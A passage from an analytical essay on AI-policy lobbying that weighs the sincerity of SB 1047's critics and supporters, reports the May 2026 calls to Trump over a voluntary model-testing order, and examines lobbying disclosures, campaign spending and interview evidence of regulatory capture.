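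That was a reasonable complaint about the clause. An ambitious prosecutor might also have used it to threaten a company, even though perjury convictions are rare. The firm exaggerated when it said that developers would have to certify risks before selling their products, because the July text set the first deadline after release.

In August, Wiener removed the perjury penalty and left false statements to be covered by existing law on documents filed with public agencies, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference.

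### A false statement to two governments

Andreessen Horowitz made a clearer error in a 2023 letter to Biden, and repeated it in evidence to the British Parliament. Safety advocates often call AI models black boxes because researchers cannot fully explain how a model reaches an answer. The firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. If true, this would have removed one argument for special caution about powerful models.

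The claim wasn't true. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that the head of Google DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of models called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a Senate forum, later admitted it was wrong. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, admitted he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but said the point did not matter much to him.

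These admissions deserve some credit, but they came on social media and under pressure. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, was written by campaigners who consider advanced AI an existential danger. It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signers to correct the record with either government. Lovely reported that Casado still had the letter pinned to his profile months after conceding the error. The correction test is most useful in a case like this, because the claim was about existing science and the people who made it eventually agreed it was false.

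The false statement may not have changed any policy. The House of Lords committee that took the firm's evidence wanted Britain to pay more attention to AI's opportunities, but it also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

### Who accepted a narrower bill

Wiener's August amendments met several of the critics' objections, including the one about perjury. Casado called them "window dressing", SC Media reported.

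Andreessen Horowitz could have been sincere and still rejected the amendments. Its letter had also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce and duplicated existing criminal law, and only withdrawing the bill would have answered those objections. In that case, though, resolving its complaints about perjury and startups would not have changed its position. Wiener said in July that neither the firm nor Y Combinator had sent him detailed proposals for improving the bill.

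Anthropic's main requested change to the bill was to stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and Wiener largely granted it. The company then gave the bill cautious support. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's judgment that the remaining burdens were "likely to be manageable". He also urged the state not to use the bill's provisions "to accomplish unrelated goals". Because he was prepared to accept the law, his warning about mission creep is more informative than the same warning from a firm that opposed every version.

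Google and Meta had opposed the bill more strongly. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), and Meta said it would deter innovation. Neither company supported the bill after the amendments.

### The calls to Trump in May 2026

The lobbying against Trump's draft order on voluntary testing is a rare case in which the press reported what people told officials in private. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) pieced together the events from press accounts. In the week of the planned signing, David Sacks attended official briefings on the draft and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. By then he had left his post as AI czar for a seat on a presidential advisory council,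 as Platformer noted. On Thursday, 21 May, he called Trump to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, and Trump postponed the signing.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. If the accounts are accurate, he told officials and the president different things within days. He may have changed his mind after reading the draft more closely, but the officials who had negotiated it for weeks had little chance to answer him.

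Sacks's conduct in June is harder to explain. When Lutnick imposed an actual license requirement on Anthropic's models, Sacks defended the administration and blamed the company. He had objected even to a program that companies were free to decline, though someone could consistently oppose routine vetting and support an emergency order. His prediction was still partly right, because within about five weeks of his call, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved.

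Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies building advanced models. Musk's opposition to a voluntary program looks inconsistent, because in 2024 he had publicly supported SB 1047, which would have put mandatory duties on his own company, xAI. He might have objected specifically to giving intelligence agencies early access. Zuckerberg's call fits Meta's record better, since the company had also fought SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

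According to Techdirt, a harsh critic of Andreessen, he claimed that Biden's approach to AI would bring worse tyranny than the Communists and Fascists had imagined. Neither he nor his firm appears to have attacked the June 2026 restrictions in similar terms, though the firm had invested in OpenAI and so had a financial reason to object. This is weak evidence, because investors can complain to officials in private. But on the public record, Andreessen held Biden's reporting duty to a much stricter standard than Trump's orders to particular companies.

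### The interests of people who want regulation

In a 2023 podcast, Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, whom he divided into Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers, who profited from the ban. He said large AI companies were the bootleggers and wanted "a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). His firm would not say which companies he meant, and he sat on Meta's board at the time.

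The comparison applies equally to opponents of regulation. Academics and volunteer programmers sincerely feared for open models, while investors in AI startups had money at stake. Some people were in both groups. Lovely pointed out that Fei-Fei Li's article against SB 1047 did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's recent investment in her startup. Brookings thought she had misunderstood which developers the bill covered, but found some basis for her kill-switch warning in the bill's ambiguous wording at the time.

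Anthropic also has a lot to gain from regulation. It had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon by August 2024, and it sells itself as the safety-minded AI company, so rules that require safety work would suit it better than they would suit most of its rivals. Jack Clark, who ran its policy team, told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". The clearest evidence of its sincerity is that in February 2026 it risked its Pentagon contract by refusing to drop its remaining limits on how the military could use Claude. The refusal also won it admirers, but the company could not have known beforehand that the benefits would outweigh the harm to its business.

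OpenAI's positions have followed its interests more closely. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, before any such law was likely. When California proposed much milder duties, the company said the federal government should handle serious risks. By June 2026 it was proposing a federal law that would give the government no power to block a model. It hired Ball that month, while preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) described the company as recruiting "for the rules as hard as for the research". The best evidence against this view of OpenAI is its later support for the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits.

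Safety groups depend on donors who want regulation. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, published in From the New World, attacked the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, for taking money from people preoccupied with human extinction. The center's largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and might have gained customers from the bill. After critics pointed this out in July 2024, he gave up his shares and challenged the investors opposing the bill to do the same.

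Supporters made factual errors too. In his July letter, Wiener said that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's text at the time allowed civil penalties for any violation from 2026, even without a catastrophe. He also wrote that only models costing more than $100 million were covered, but the minimum did not apply to large fine-tuning runs. Andreessen Horowitz was right about this gap but wrong to say that anyone who modified a model in any way would fall under the law. The August amendments brought the bill much closer to Wiener's description.

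Polls deserve the same suspicion. The day after Trump postponed the May order, the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published a poll of Republican voters. It found that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. The institute was campaigning for such rules, and few respondents were likely to favor releasing a model described to them as a threat.

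### What disclosures, donations and interviews show

Federal law requires organizations to report what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they lobby on. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles these reports, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up 41% from 2023. The dollar amounts below cover all of a company's federal lobbying.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lobbying on AI | 458 | 648 |
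| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million |

Meta spent almost ten times as much on federal lobbying in 2024 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but much of that went to issues such as privacy and child safety. The disclosure reports don't list AI spending separately, and they usually don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. They also don't cover lobbying in Sacramento, where SB 1047 was decided.

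Campaign money is easier to interpret because the groups that spend it choose sides. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mostly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side that Brad Carson co-founded. On these early figures, opponents of strict rules had at least five times as much money. Brockman gave as an individual, but his donation is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's later support for the New York law.

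Interviews can reveal some of the influence that disclosures miss. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how companies try to capture American regulation. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that reaches officials in nine.

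The people interviewed for the study worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, or rules that favored some goals over others. Andreessen and Sacks described a different danger, heavy rules that protect large companies. The study shows what informed people believed in 2024, but 17 interviews cannot establish how often companies captured regulators or which kind of capture is more common.

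### What the tests cannot show

A group can pass the consistency test because it always defends the same interest. Ball and OpenAI came to support audits they had once resisted. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either change came from new evidence and how much from Ball's new job or OpenAI's upcoming share sale.

The private-message test depends on leaks. Sacks looks worse than most of the people discussed here partly because somebody told reporters what he said in a briefing and on a phone call. Nobody has published comparable accounts of what Anthropic's or OpenAI's lobbyists told the officials who wrote the draft, so some speakers may have a clean record only because nobody leaked what they said.

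The tests also treat each organization as having a single view. Andreessen Horowitz includes both Casado, who admitted an error, and whoever decided not to send a correction to London. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety broadly supported SB 1047 and were annoyed by Anthropic's request to weaken it.

Whether someone sincerely fears a slippery slope doesn't affect how likely one measure is to lead to a stricter one. Even if Sacks had been completely candid in May 2026, the June order would have been just as likely to turn into licensing.
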